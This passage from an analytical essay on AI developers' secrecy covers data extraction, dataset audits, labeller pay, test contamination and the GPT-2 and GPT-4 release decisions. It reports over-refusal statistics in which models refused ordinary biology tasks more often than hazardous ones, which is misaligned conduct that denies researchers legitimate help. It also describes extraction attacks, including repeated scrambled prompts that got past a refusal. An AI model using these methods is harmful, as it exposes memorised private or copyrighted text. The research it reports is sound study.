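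The researchers' nine-terabyte collection missed a lot of text that was online. They searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150, compared with 70 in the collection. Neither method can detect text that was never on the public web, such as a licensed archive or something a customer typed.

An ordinary privacy test would have missed most of this too. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of passages it had already recited under the attack, it completed only 3.5% of them. A sister model not trained for chat completed 75% of them. So the chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it. Testing the original model, before chat training, would have been easier, but OpenAI had not released it.

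OpenAI therefore withheld both GPT-3.5-turbo's training data and the version of the model that outsiders could best have tested. It had also published nothing about how it made the model, which later showed the bias against Black applicants. Nasr and colleagues presume that companies keep training sets secret to protect their data collection methods and to hide private or licensed material; neither reason concerns catastrophic misuse.

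The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank OpenAI for working with them to mitigate it. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* reports that ChatGPT soon began to answer requests to repeat a word forever with a warning about its rules. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* points out that the terms of service banned automated extraction of data but did not mention repeated words. Blocking the prompt protects people whose details the model memorised, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the memorised text is still there.

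OpenAI called this kind of repetition a "rare bug" that it was working to eliminate, in a January 2024 response to a *New York Times* lawsuit over copied articles. It also suggested that the newspaper might have manipulated its prompts, according to Fortune (2024).

Two years later the bug was still easy to find in some systems. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but the researchers tried hundreds of scrambled versions of the request until one worked, and the model then produced 95.8% of the book. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced only 4%, after more than 5,000 attempts.

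Most of the books the researchers tried yielded 10% or less, and all four models have since been superseded. Famous novels also appear many times on the web, so a model is more likely to memorise them than somebody's address. The study is still relevant to privacy because the memorisation mechanism is the same. The researchers told all four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. The method still worked on some systems when the 90 days ran out.

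### Why people cannot tell whether a model used their data

Extraction finds whatever training text a model happens to reproduce. It is harder to find out whether a model was trained on one particular document, such as a medical record or an old blog. The usual method is a membership inference test, which measures how well the model predicts the document, on the theory that models are better at predicting text they were trained on.

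Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why such a test would not convince a court. The accuser has to show that the test rarely blames an innocent developer. In other words, this probability has to be small:

**false positive rate = P(the test says "used" | the model was trained without the document)**

To estimate it, the accuser must know how the model would have behaved without the document. But outsiders do not know what else was in the training set, and even if they did, they could not afford to retrain a large model.

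Researchers have tried to get around this by running the test on documents written after the model's training ended, which the model cannot have seen. But these documents also mention later dates and events, so the test may only be distinguishing old text from new. Comparing a published article with its unpublished draft also fails, because other people quote and discuss the article once it is out, and a model can learn its contents from them without having seen the original.

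One sound method is to plant a marker in advance. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to every article. It can later ask how well the model predicts the real number compared with all the others that might have been chosen. If there are *N* possible numbers and the real one ranks among the top *k*, then

**false positive rate ≤ k / N**

If a number in an article was chosen at random from a billion possibilities and a model ranks it in the top ten, the chance of wrongly concluding that the model was trained on the article is at most one in 100 million. A model that wasn't trained on the article is no more likely to rank that number highly than any other. Zhang and colleagues also accept as proof watermarks hidden in the data and the extraction of long passages, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance.

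These methods suit publishers better than private individuals, since someone whose details went online in 2015 did not plant a marker in them. Ranking the numbers also requires the model's probability scores, which commercial services often do not reveal; Ahmed and colleagues had to work without them. Models memorise only a fraction of their training data, so a failed extraction does not show that the data was absent from training.

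Better tests for detecting training data may not help much. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) scaled up one of the strongest known methods to models with up to a billion weights. The method could detect training data, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those experiments were possible because the researchers trained the models themselves. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) could compare 18 such tests because it used OLMo 2, a model whose training data is publicly documented. It found that curated mathematical data is much easier to detect than any other kind.

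A developer could answer the question directly by searching its own records. Nobody has shown how an outsider could reliably answer it without the developer's help.

### What open datasets revealed

LAION-5B shows what outsiders can find when they can search the data. LAION, a non-profit, released it in 2022 as a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen were trained on parts of it.

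*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, searched LAION's data for hateful content. It is one of several dataset audits that, according to Casper and colleagues, found hateful and sexual material that earlier users had overlooked. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known abuse images, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected ones.

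LAION took the dataset down immediately. LAION (2024) then checked the dataset's links against lists from child protection organisations and released a cleaned version the following August. It removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 from the Stanford report, according to The Decoder. Many of the links were probably already dead.

The finding also led people to particular models. Thiel asked companies to withdraw models that had been trained on the old dataset and could still produce abuse images. Eight months after the original report, the company Runway removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from a popular download site, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports.

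Outsiders cannot start this process with a closed dataset. They have no way to find out whether a company that keeps its data private has filtered it far better than LAION did or has the same images, and the people in the images have no one to ask. This puts open developers at a disadvantage, because the public learns about their mistakes but not those of their closed competitors.

### When openness exposes people

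A serious objection to publishing a dataset is that doing so can itself violate the privacy of the people in it. The best evidence comes from an audit of CommonPool, an open successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion images and captions. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report finding credit card and passport numbers in the dataset, and estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés. CommonPool's creators had used software to blur faces, but it missed at least 100 million real ones.

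Some of the protections made things worse. To blur the faces, CommonPool's creators published the position of every face the software detected, so anyone could use the same list to cut the faces out. LAION offered a search tool to help people find and remove their own pictures, but a stalker could use it just as easily. Opting out also requires people to know that they are in the dataset. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. When Hong and colleagues wrote, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times, and its licence did not forbid commercial use.

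In PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Thiel himself argues that a collection like LAION-5B belonged in a research operation, if anywhere, and needed much more rigorous attention before anyone made it public.

The objection is right about unrestricted downloads. A file of passport numbers helps criminals hurt people, so *p* × *H* in the rule for withholding is well above zero. But secrecy does not remove the passport numbers from the training data. ChatGPT's training set was closed, and the model still output real people's contact details. Hong and colleagues were able to find the résumés in CommonPool only because they had access to the data.

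A developer can let outsiders inspect its training data without giving everyone a copy. It could let approved auditors run searches on its own computers, or it could look up a person's details when that person asks. It could also publish a list of sources, which carries much less risk than publishing the data. Privacy, which has little to do with catastrophic misuse, is a good reason for a company to be careful about how it opens its training data, but not a good reason to refuse to let anyone check it.

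### Finding the workers

Labour abuses are harder to investigate from outside, because a chatbot's answers reveal almost nothing about the people who helped to train it. Developers often hire an outsourcing company, which hires the workers or subcontracts the job. The contractor may use a code name for the project, so that workers do not know whose model they are working on, and may make them sign non-disclosure agreements. Workers then may not know which company to complain about, or may be afraid to speak. A journalist who starts with the developer has no list of its contractors.

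In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, written for *TIME*, Perrigo (2023) got around this secrecy by using hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewing four workers. The workers stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. Three contracts for the work were worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. The most junior workers earned a basic $170 a month, plus about $70 for the explicit material. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52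 an hour.

The two sides disagreed about much of the rest.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

Sama would not say which jobs paid at the top of its range, and said the $12.50 also had to cover offices, benefits and managers. The payslips are strong evidence on pay, but on workload and counselling a reader has to weigh the accounts of a few workers against that of a company with a reputation to protect. All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read.

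OpenAI told *TIME* that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said its "previous understanding" was that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama limited their exposure to explicit material. OpenAI later made a similar statement about opting out in the footnote that earned it a point for labour protections on GPT-4. The words "previous understanding" suggest that the company had relied on what its contractor told it, and a developer that does this may sincerely publish false statements about its workers.

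OpenAI did not disclose the names of its outsourcing companies, and Perrigo could not establish whether it used others for this project. OpenAI gave a safety reason for the work, since labelling harmful text helps keep it out of a model's answers. But Perrigo's article contains no safety reason for hiding who did the work or what they earned, and it is hard to think of one for keeping wages secret.

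Exposure harmed the workers as well. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said it did so because OpenAI's instructions for a separate project had referred to illegal categories of images. OpenAI called that a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Managers told four employees that the reason was an earlier *TIME* investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to worse-paid projects, and some lost their jobs. One worker said the job had been a way for them to provide for their families.

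Scrutiny has also given workers some power. The Facebook investigation led to a lawsuit against the company in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

The pay figures are from 2021 and 2022 and cover one contractor and one small project, so they do not show what data workers earn in 2026. Developers could disclose this, but the transparency index found that several disclose nothing about how they acquire their data. Until companies publish pay figures, outsiders depend on leaked payslips. Outsiders could check far more if companies listed their contractors, published the hourly rate in each contract, and allowed workers to talk about their own pay and conditions.

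## Which secrets would help an attacker and which would help an auditor

A list of a developer's labelling contractors would be very useful to a labour investigator and almost useless to someone planning an attack. Model weights would be more useful to the attacker than to the investigator.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire, like Shevlane and Dafoe, weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Swire (2006) added in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that disclosure's effects on security and on competition are largely independent.

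The table below adapts Swire's scheme. The attacker is someone attempting catastrophic misuse, an auditor of present harms replaces the defender, and commercial value has its own column. The ratings are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Item | Value to an attacker | Value to an auditor of present harms | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High | Medium | High |
| Architecture and size | Low to medium | Low | Medium |
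| Training recipe | Medium | Medium | High |
| Contents of the training data | Disputed | High | High |
| List of data sources | Low | High | Medium |
| Filtering rules for the data | Disputed | High | Medium |
| Names of data-labelling contractors | Very low | High | Low to medium |
| Wages and working conditions | None | High | Low |
| Instructions to people who rate answers | Low, except on dangerous topics | High | Medium |
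| Dangerous-knowledge test questions | High | Low | Low |
| Test methods, sample sizes and scores | Low | Medium to high | Low |
| Error rates by group | Very low | High | Low |
| Complaint counts | Very low | High | Low |
| Usage statistics | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Details of safeguards | High | Medium | Medium |
| Raw reasoning traces | Disputed | Medium to high | High |
| Unpublished research | Varies | Varies | Often high |

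Only weights, questions about dangerous knowledge and the details of safeguards are clearly very useful to attackers, and investigators of bias, privacy or labour usually need other information more. An auditor can learn something from weights, but they may not explain a bias, as the two Llama models showed.

Information with a low rating can still be of some use to an attacker. A fraudster could use a face-matching system's error rates by group to decide whom to impersonate. That crime would affect only a few people, though, and the banks that use the system need the same figures to prevent it. Complaints can contain medical details or a working trick for getting past a filter, so a developer should publish counts and categories but keep the messages private.

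A description of how a safety filter recognises dangerous requests would help an attacker get round it, but the filter's error rates are much safer to publish. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 ordinary research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. Across 16 set-ups, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the ordinary tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every set-up refused ordinary tasks more often than hazardous ones. Biologists whose legitimate work is blocked can cite these figures when they complain.

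### Training data, filtering rules and reasoning traces

The safety argument for keeping training data secret is that a well-chosen dataset can itself help an attacker. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) lists powerful datasets for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) among the "capability keys" that bring out unexpected abilities in a model at little extra cost. If a developer had collected and cleaned thousands of virology protocols, releasing them would save an attacker some of that work.

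Most training data would be of little use to an attacker, but auditors need it to trace biases and find personal information. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) argue in *BioTIER* that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe. A developer could withhold that fraction and let auditors search the rest.

Filtering rules are harder to classify, because a good safety measure creates the secret. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the highest-risk biology from training data altogether. A developer that does so has a list of what it removed, and an attacker could use that list to learn what to look for. If the model's weights were public, the attacker could then try to train the missing material back in.

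Filters can also remove material by mistake. A rule against pages with sexual words might delete health advice for gay teenagers, and an auditor who saw only the model's poor answers could not tell why they were poor. Developers could publish their rules on sexual content, languages and writing quality, and keep the biology list confidential.

A raw reasoning trace is the working text a model produces before its final answer. Developers have a real safety reason to hide traces, because a model can write out dangerous details there and then decline to answer. Marshall and colleagues allowed for this in their tests by grading the trace as the answer when a model returned an empty answer but they could recover the trace. Developers also have a commercial reason to hide traces, since rivals can train their own models on them.

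A model's reasoning trace can show an auditor something that its answer does not. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 coding problems that the company considered almost impossible. One problem's hidden tests required a setting that the instructions never mentioned. The model's trace included the approximate version of the software that had introduced the setting, so its training data had evidently included information about that change.

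A hiring model's reasoning trace might mention an applicant's race. A trace that didn't mention race would be only weak evidence of fairness, because models' explanations are unreliable. Still, traces from hiring decisions are of almost no use to an attacker, and a developer could give them to auditors while hiding traces about pathogens.

### Secret tests

Developers have a good reason to hide even harmless test questions, because a model trained on the questions or answers can score well from memory. This is known as contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to check whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized any of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. All three reproduced material from it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's reference number.

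*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the effect on scores. The study covered 20 tests and four publicly available base models, which have not yet had chat training. It gave each model some solved examples and a new question, then let the model keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited other questions and answers from the same test, including a typing error in one case. It leaked 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 9.1% for a DeepSeek model.

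Counting every leaked question as wrong reduced ERNIE's average score from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four. The correction is harsh, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without relying on the leak, but the DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points under the same rule. Deleting exact copies of a test from training data does not fully solve the problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions can still give answers away.

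Contamination justifies hiding a test's questions and answers, but not the number of questions, who wrote them, the grading method or the model's score, since none of these reveals an answer. A detailed description might help a developer train for the style of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two models scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on slightly changed versions of familiar coding tasks. But test-makers can deal with this by writing new questions, without keeping the method secret.

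BioTIER is a good example of how open a restricted biology test can be. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, built it to check whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues published:

- the risk categories and the number of prompts in each: 249 on the most dangerous topics, 149 on research with both beneficial and harmful uses, and 144 that models should answer;
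- the qualifications of the 15 experts who wrote the prompts;
- the grading method, in which three AI models voted on whether an answer contained the substance requested, with ten attempts per prompt;
- the scores of 52 models.

They held back the full set of prompts, which they share on request with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. They also withheld the name of one dangerous theme on which most models answered every question, and reserved some questions to detect contamination later.

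Outsiders can still learn a lot from what Marshall and colleagues published. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Sonnet also refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts. Between May and a repeat test on 2 July 2026, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on dangerous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. Naming permissive models is a small attention hazard, but an attacker could find them by asking a few questions.

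Published numbers also let outsiders compare a company's promises with independent results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's pass mark for an internal test, which is answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. On BioTIER, xAI's Grok 4.20 answered about one in five dangerous prompts in May and nearly one in three in July. The tests are different, so these results don't prove that xAI missed its own mark, but they are a good reason to ask whether it did.

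However, hiding the questions prevents outsiders from checking whether they are any good. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. A secret virology test could have just as many bad questions without outsiders knowing.

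*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, offers a way to reduce how much secrecy limits outside scrutiny. It asks developers to publish the number of questions, the scoring method, the uncertainty in the results, a comparison with human performance and at least one example, with dangerous details removed if necessary. A developer that leaves out something sensitive should show it to an independent body and include a statement from that body in the report.

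### The withholding rule with numbers

The rule for withholding compares the expected harm from misuse, *p* × *H*, with the value to defenders and to outside accountability, *D* + *A*. The numbers in this example are invented. A catastrophe counts as 1,000,000 units of harm, and *D* and *A* use the same units.

| Item | *p* | *D* + *A* | *p* × *H* | If *p* is 100 times higher | If *p* is 100 times lower |
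|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of data-labelling contractors | 1 in 1 billion | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0.001: publish | 0.1: publish | 0.00001: publish |
| Training recipe | 1 in 100,000 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 10: publish | 1,000: **withhold** | 0.1: publish |
| Set of virology questions | 1 in 10,000 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 100: withhold | 10,000: withhold | 1: **publish** |

The contractor list has a tiny *p* instead of zero because an attacker might conceivably bribe a labeller to corrupt the training data. Even so, its answer never changes. The recipe flips when *p* rises, and the virology questions flip when it falls. The tipping point for each item is

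**p = (D + A) / H**

The threshold is 1 in 20,000 for both the contractor list and the recipe. To change the answer, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of five for the recipe and by a factor of 50,000 for the contractor list.

Publishing the virology questions would spoil the test for defenders. That loss should be counted in *D* and could make it negative. The developer would then have reason to hide the questions even at the lowest value of *p*.

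A disagreement by a factor of 100 is quite plausible. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which novices using AI models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better overall at virology-related laboratory work. The models seemed to help with some steps, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents outscored the median biologist on three tasks involving DNA design and laboratory robots. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote robot instructions that assembled the DNA correctly in all three real laboratory runs. The tasks relied heavily on coding, which probably put the biologists at a disadvantage.

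An analyst who emphasises the trial might choose a very different value of *p* from one who emphasises the robot, and the two would then disagree about publishing the recipe. Both would publish the contractor list, however worried they were about AI. Kembery's examples show why the recipe is hard to judge. Efficiency techniques can make AI cheaper and reduce its energy use, but they also make dangerous models cheaper to build.

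### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A defender of secrecy can reach a different answer by increasing *H* and leaving *p* unchanged. If the catastrophe is human extinction, and the harm includes the loss of everyone who might have lived in the future, *H* might be 100 billion units instead of one million. For the contractor list, *p* × *H* is then 100, which is more than 50, so the rule permits secrecy. A large enough *H* could justify hiding anything.

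Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging. It is hard to dismiss because ignoring small probabilities altogether would be reckless. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic is an excellent reason not to publish something.

But the risk of an enormous harm can also be a reason to publish, as it is when only outsiders would catch a dangerous defect. A journalist with the contractor list might discover that someone had bribed a labeller. Only evidence about the particular item can show whether publishing it is more likely to enable the harm or to expose it.

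A developer should therefore have to explain how disclosure could lead to harm. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which type of attacker a test is about, how the attack would work and which AI ability would make it possible. A developer that wants to keep something secret could answer similar questions, in confidence if the answers are themselves dangerous. Kembery criticises the AI company Conjecture's 2022 policy on information hazards because an appointed coordinator could classify information without giving reasons, and nobody was accountable for mistakes.

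This requirement could miss a danger that nobody has thought of yet. A short delay before publication is a reasonable precaution because it gives specialists time to look for one. If they find nothing, permanent secrecy is much harder to defend.

The developer should also provide evidence of marginal risk. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks from language models, defends its own publication on this basis, arguing that people can already use public tools to exploit the weakness it describes, while defenders lack an equivalent capability. The study still restricts access to its prompts and leaves out the most worrying sequences the models generated.

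Conclusive proof is too strict a requirement, though, because trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. Kembery suggests more caution where harm would be irreversible. By that standard, fairly weak evidence could justify withholding model weights that might help someone cause a pandemic, but it would not justify withholding complaint counts.

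Finally, a secret should have an expiry date, when the developer must either publish the information or make a new case for hiding it. For instance, the names of the encryption algorithms that AI models weakened in 2026 could stay secret until most organisations have replaced them. A method for making a virus more dangerous might need to stay secret indefinitely, through repeated renewals. Expiry should trigger a review rather than automatic publication, because better AI models could make harmless-looking information more useful to attackers.

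### Harmless pieces that combine

Even an item that seems harmless on its own might become dangerous when combined with others. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic theory. Since 11 September 2001, the US government has increasingly used it to resist requests for documents, according to the legal website Just Security.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that insignificant facts can become significant together, but observes that people usually invoke the theory to argue for something. The legal scholar David Pozen, writing in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005, considered the theory essentially valid but warned that officials applied it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse. An AI company could do the same, since it can always claim that some unknown attacker already has the other facts needed to make a disclosure dangerous.

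Combining individual steps is a real concern in biology. Liu and colleagues chose three tasks as possible steps toward obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence: designing fragments, getting them past DNA suppliers' checks, and programming a robot to assemble them. The first and last are ordinary laboratory skills. The researchers published the general design of all three tasks, but addressed the combined risk by withholding the most dangerous part, the prompt for getting past the checks.

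Researchers can sometimes measure how much a combination adds. Marshall and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get more answers by using several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and using six models raised the total only to 388. Combining three more heavily guarded models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 9.3% more answers than GPT-5.5 alone. These results don't show whether the answers would add up to a workable plan, but they are better evidence than a general claim that harmless pieces of information can become dangerous when combined.

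Of the items in the inventory, the architecture, training recipe, data sources and filtering rules could together help someone rebuild a model, so a developer should judge the risk of disclosing them as a group as well as separately. Wages, complaint counts and error rates would not help anyone do that, however many of them a company publishes. A developer that withholds an item because it could be combined with others should have to name the others and explain what the withheld item adds.

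Investigators depend on combinations too: Perrigo's payslips would have revealed much less without the contracts.

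## Models and research withheld, and the charge that safety is a cover

Developers often give one general reason for withholding a lot of material at once, and rarely defend each item separately. Critics suspect that safety is a cover for commercial secrecy. This charge has two versions, which need different evidence.

One charge is that executives cite safety without believing it, because it sounds better than admitting that they want to keep something from competitors. Another is that citing safety protects commercial secrets from challenge, whether or not the executives believe the danger is real. If a company refuses to publish its training recipe because rivals would copy it, a regulator can ask whether the public interest outweighs the company's profits. If the company says instead that the recipe could help someone start a pandemic, the regulator looks reckless for pressing the point,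 and the company can add that its evidence is too dangerous to share.

Evidence of insincerity has to be about what people thought, such as an internal message or an unguarded remark in an interview. Evidence of shielding can come from what a company withholds and whom it allows to check. Four tests are useful:

1. Does the withholding follow the hazard item by item? A company worried about misuse would hide the dangerous parts of a report and publish the rest.
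2. Would the secrecy survive if the company had no competitors?
3. Does the company show the material in confidence to people who are not rivals, such as a government institute or a university laboratory?
4. Does the secrecy end when the danger passes?

A case can fail a test without anyone having lied. The company may have hidden harmless material along with dangerous material because nobody took the time to separate them. But if a case fails most of the tests, safety explains little of the secrecy.

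### GPT-2 (2019)

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several convincing paragraphs on many subjects. It published a paper and a smaller version of the model, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to fear of misuse, including fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today."

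In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, reported that many academics thought OpenAI's only reason for withholding GPT-2 was to generate media hype. Howard took the worry about releasing it more seriously. He estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000, so withholding it would give people at least a couple of months to prepare. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, while small organisations that might help build defences could not. Howard concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

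The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The digital rights group EFF took no side on the decision but thought OpenAI had handled the release badly, and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

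For nine months, outsiders could study the full model only if OpenAI chose them as partners or they built a copy. In May OpenAI gave the two largest versions to partners in AI and security research. It also published a larger version than the one already public, part of the training data, and about 250,000 sample outputs from each version. It released the full model in November.

By then, researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for an already public version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had nevertheless seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far," and others had released larger models. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the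 complete model. This evidence doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is hard to explain as commercial secrecy. OpenAI sold no language models in 2019, let outside partners study the version it considered most dangerous, and released that version within the year. Withholding the model did bring OpenAI a great deal of attention, so the academics may have been partly right about the publicity, but publicity does not explain the partnerships or the eventual release.

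The risk of misuse is a weaker explanation for withholding the training data. The data consisted of text from eight million web pages, and OpenAI had described how it chose them. Withholding it would have slowed anyone copying the model, but it also kept auditors from tracing the model's biases to their source. OpenAI ran its own tests for gender, racial and religious bias and admitted they were "not comprehensive."

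*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release, because auditors might otherwise fear losing their access if they share unflattering results. A staged release also works only if the weights do not leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and that someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

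### GPT-4 (2023)

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers on 14 March 2023. Its 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. One graph shows how accurately OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models, but it gives computing power only relative to GPT-4's, so readers cannot work out the actual amount.

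OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4." Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He expected this to change as models became powerful enough to cause great harm, and said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in the past. *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* (Kahn, 2023) also reports that competition was the priority at the time and safety would be in the future.

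These remarks count against the insincerity charge, since a company trying to pass off commercial secrecy as safety would not normally have its chief scientist tell two reporters that competition mattered more. But they fit the shielding charge fairly well, because readers of the technical report alone could not tell how much weight OpenAI gave each reason, or which omissions had anything to do with safety.

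Some of the omissions clearly had little to do with safety. Kahn includes GPT-4's carbon footprint among the things OpenAI would not reveal. That figure would be useless to a terrorist, but a competitor could use it to estimate how much computing power the model needed. Sutskever told Vincent that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters.

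Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reports that Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, found it hard to believe that competition and safety were OpenAI's only reasons for hiding the data, since hiding it also makes it harder for people to sue over copied work. Vincent asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material and got no reply. That December, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. None of this shows why OpenAI hid the data, but it may have had a legal motive in addition to the two reasons it gave.

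Critics specified what outsiders had lost. Schmidt argued that people can't decide where not to use a model unless they know which biases its data contains. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither the emissions nor the hours of human work behind GPT-4. Two months earlier, *TIME* had revealed what Kenyan workers were paid to make ChatGPT safer.

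Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, accused OpenAI of "willfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies." Her paper urged developers to document their training data carefully. If documentation is a safety measure, as Bender holds, it makes little sense to withhold it for the sake of safety. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, was blunter: "They are just protecting their place in the market."

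Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for sharing less. She worried that AI was advancing faster than society could adapt. But she did not want individual companies to make these decisions, and called for independent third parties to have a larger role.

OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing competitive and safety concerns against the scientific value of openness, but it set no date. It gave some academic institutions access to its systems, but using a model does not reveal what data it was trained on.

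OpenAI was more open about dangers than about methods. Interconnects' *GPT4*, a review in an AI research newsletter, called the technical report a scientific dud but praised the system card as a roadmap for anyone looking for flaws in their own product. The review also criticised the lack of ethicists and teachers among GPT-4's outside testers, who came from fields such as AI alignment, cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. So the outsiders OpenAI let in were mostly looking for something other than the present harms that Schmidt and Luccioni had raised.

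### OpenAI's hidden reasoning (2024)

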